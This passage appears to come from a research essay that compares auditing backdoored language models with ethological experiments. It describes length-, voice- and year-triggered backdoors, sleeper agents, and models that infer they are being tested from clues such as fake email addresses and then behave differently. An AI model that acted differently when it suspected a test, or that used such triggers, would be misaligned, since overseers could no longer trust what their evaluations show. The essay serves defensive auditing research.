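Input length can also be a trigger. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, planted backdoors that activated once a conversation reached a certain length. An ordinary conversation could grow long enough to make the model misuse a tool, without any suspicious text from an attacker. The closest parallel in the stickleback is the breeding season, which is not a feature of the rival. But the season only makes a male ready to fight when he sees a rival's red belly, while length alone can activate a backdoor.

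Deleting sentences one at a time would give misleading results for a backdoor triggered by prompt length. Suppose the backdoor activates at 2,000 tokens and the auditor has a triggered prompt of 2,005. Deleting any sentence of six or more tokens would stop the payload, so each of these sentences would seem to be a necessary cue. The auditor could avoid this mistake by replacing each sentence with another of the same token length. The payload would still appear whatever the new words were, which would suggest that length is the trigger.

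Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, used a particular person's voice as the trigger in speech models. The speech recognizer Whisper-medium transcribed 90 percent of the target speaker's recordings as "I am hacked", compared with about 2 percent of other speakers' recordings. A correct transcript doesn't depend on who is speaking, so an auditor could not find the trigger by reading correct transcripts.

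With the recordings, the auditor could vary the voice much as Tinbergen varied his dummies, by having several people read the same sentence and then changing the pitch or speed of the target's voice. Animals can also learn to respond to individuals, so a speaker's voice is closer to the stimuli ethologists study than input length is. Krčo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean speech removed the backdoor.

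In other cases, the training data contains neither the trigger nor the payload. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the benevolent goals of the Terminator character in the later films. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the model adopted the character's murderous goals from the first film, which is set in that year. The link between the year and those goals must have come from information about the films that the model learned before fine-tuning.

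Betley and colleagues also trained models to act as different US presidents in response to strings of digits that contained the president's number in a fixed position. In the string 57201609, for example, the digits 16 stand for Abraham Lincoln, the 16th president. The training data omitted some presidents. Some runs learned the general rule and acted as the right president even for the omitted numbers, but other runs with different random seeds did not. An auditor with all the training data could not have told from it which runs would respond to the omitted numbers.

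### Acting on a conclusion

A model might also behave differently, even if no attacker planted a trigger, because it has inferred something about its situation, such as that someone is testing it. Hubinger and colleagues built their sleeper agents partly to study this kind of danger, but they themselves put the conditional behavior into the models. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, their results do not show that models become deceptive on their own.

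The analogy fits worst when a model's behavior depends on inferring that it is being tested. A model could suspect a test because of an invented company name, an implausibly easy opportunity to steal money, or a remark by the user. None of these clues is necessary, and a new one could work the first time it appears. The inference would probably also use abilities that the model needs for other tasks, so disabling them would impair those tasks too. Unlike a fixed action pattern, the model's subsequent behavior could vary with its aims and opportunities.

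Weighing evidence may nevertheless produce an additive pattern like that of heterogeneous summation. Suppose a model starts with a 10 percent estimate that it is in a test, and each of two independent clues is four times as likely to appear in a test as in real use. By the rules of probability, one clue should raise the estimate to 31 percent and both should raise it to 64 percent. The effects of the clues add up on the log-odds scale. An additive pattern of responses therefore can't show whether a model is weighing evidence or reacting to separate cues.

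An auditor could learn more by leaving a clue in place and changing what it implies. Suppose a model behaves more cautiously when all the customers in a file have obviously fake email addresses. The auditor adds a note that the company replaced the real addresses to protect customers' privacy. If the model had inferred from the addresses that it was being tested, the note should weaken their effect. If the addresses work like a sign stimulus, the effect should remain, just as Lorenz's bathing suit provoked his jackdaws even though they knew him well.

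The note might also happen to work as an inhibitory cue, so the auditor should try several differently worded explanations and unrelated notes of the same length. A model could also use both processes. If many tests in its training contained the same odd phrase, it might react directly to the phrase and still be able to infer a test from other evidence.

The 1984 example lies between a trigger and an inference. The year is a short, fixed cue, but its effect depends on what the model knows about the films. An experimenter could replace the number with a description, such as "the year after 1983". If the description worked equally well, the model would be responding to the date's meaning and not only to its digits.

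### Copies, relatives and species

Auditors have much better experimental access than ethologists did. The great tits that Taylor and colleagues studied kept learning during the tests, becoming more selective in one experiment and less selective in the other. An auditor can avoid this by starting every test from an identical copy of the model. If the model is an agent that saves notes between tasks, the auditor must also delete the notes.

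Copies of a model also make it easier to check earlier work. To repeat Tinbergen's gull experiment about 60 years later, ten Cate and colleagues needed replicas of his cardboard heads and a new set of chicks. A researcher who has a model's files can give the same prompts to the same model. This advantage shrinks when a company offers the model only over the internet, since the company may change or withdraw it between tests.

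Small samples remain a problem, however, if researchers want to draw conclusions about backdoors in general. With 10,000 prompts, they can measure one model's activation rate precisely but learn little about other models. Suppose three models with the same planted trigger have activation rates of 20, 60 and 90 percent, each measured with 10,000 prompts to within about one percentage point. The average is 57 percent, with a standard error of about 20 points as an estimate for other models trained the same way.

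Such differences occur in practice. The 90 percent activation rate for Whisper-medium was an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points. In the sleeper-agent replication, training on helpful answers mostly stopped the payload with one optimizer but not with another. Researchers who want a general result therefore need to repeat the training as well as the tests. Souly and colleagues, for example, trained each of their 24 configurations with three random seeds.

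Ethologists could often generalize from a few sticklebacks because members of a species share most of their genes and develop in similar surroundings. Two models with the same trigger need not share anything comparable. The closest equivalent to a species may be a set of models fine-tuned from one poisoned original, since they all start with the same backdoor. But further training can weaken the backdoor by different amounts, as it did in Zhan and colleagues' three coding agents. An auditor who finds a trigger in one of these models should try it on the others, but cannot assume it will work equally often.
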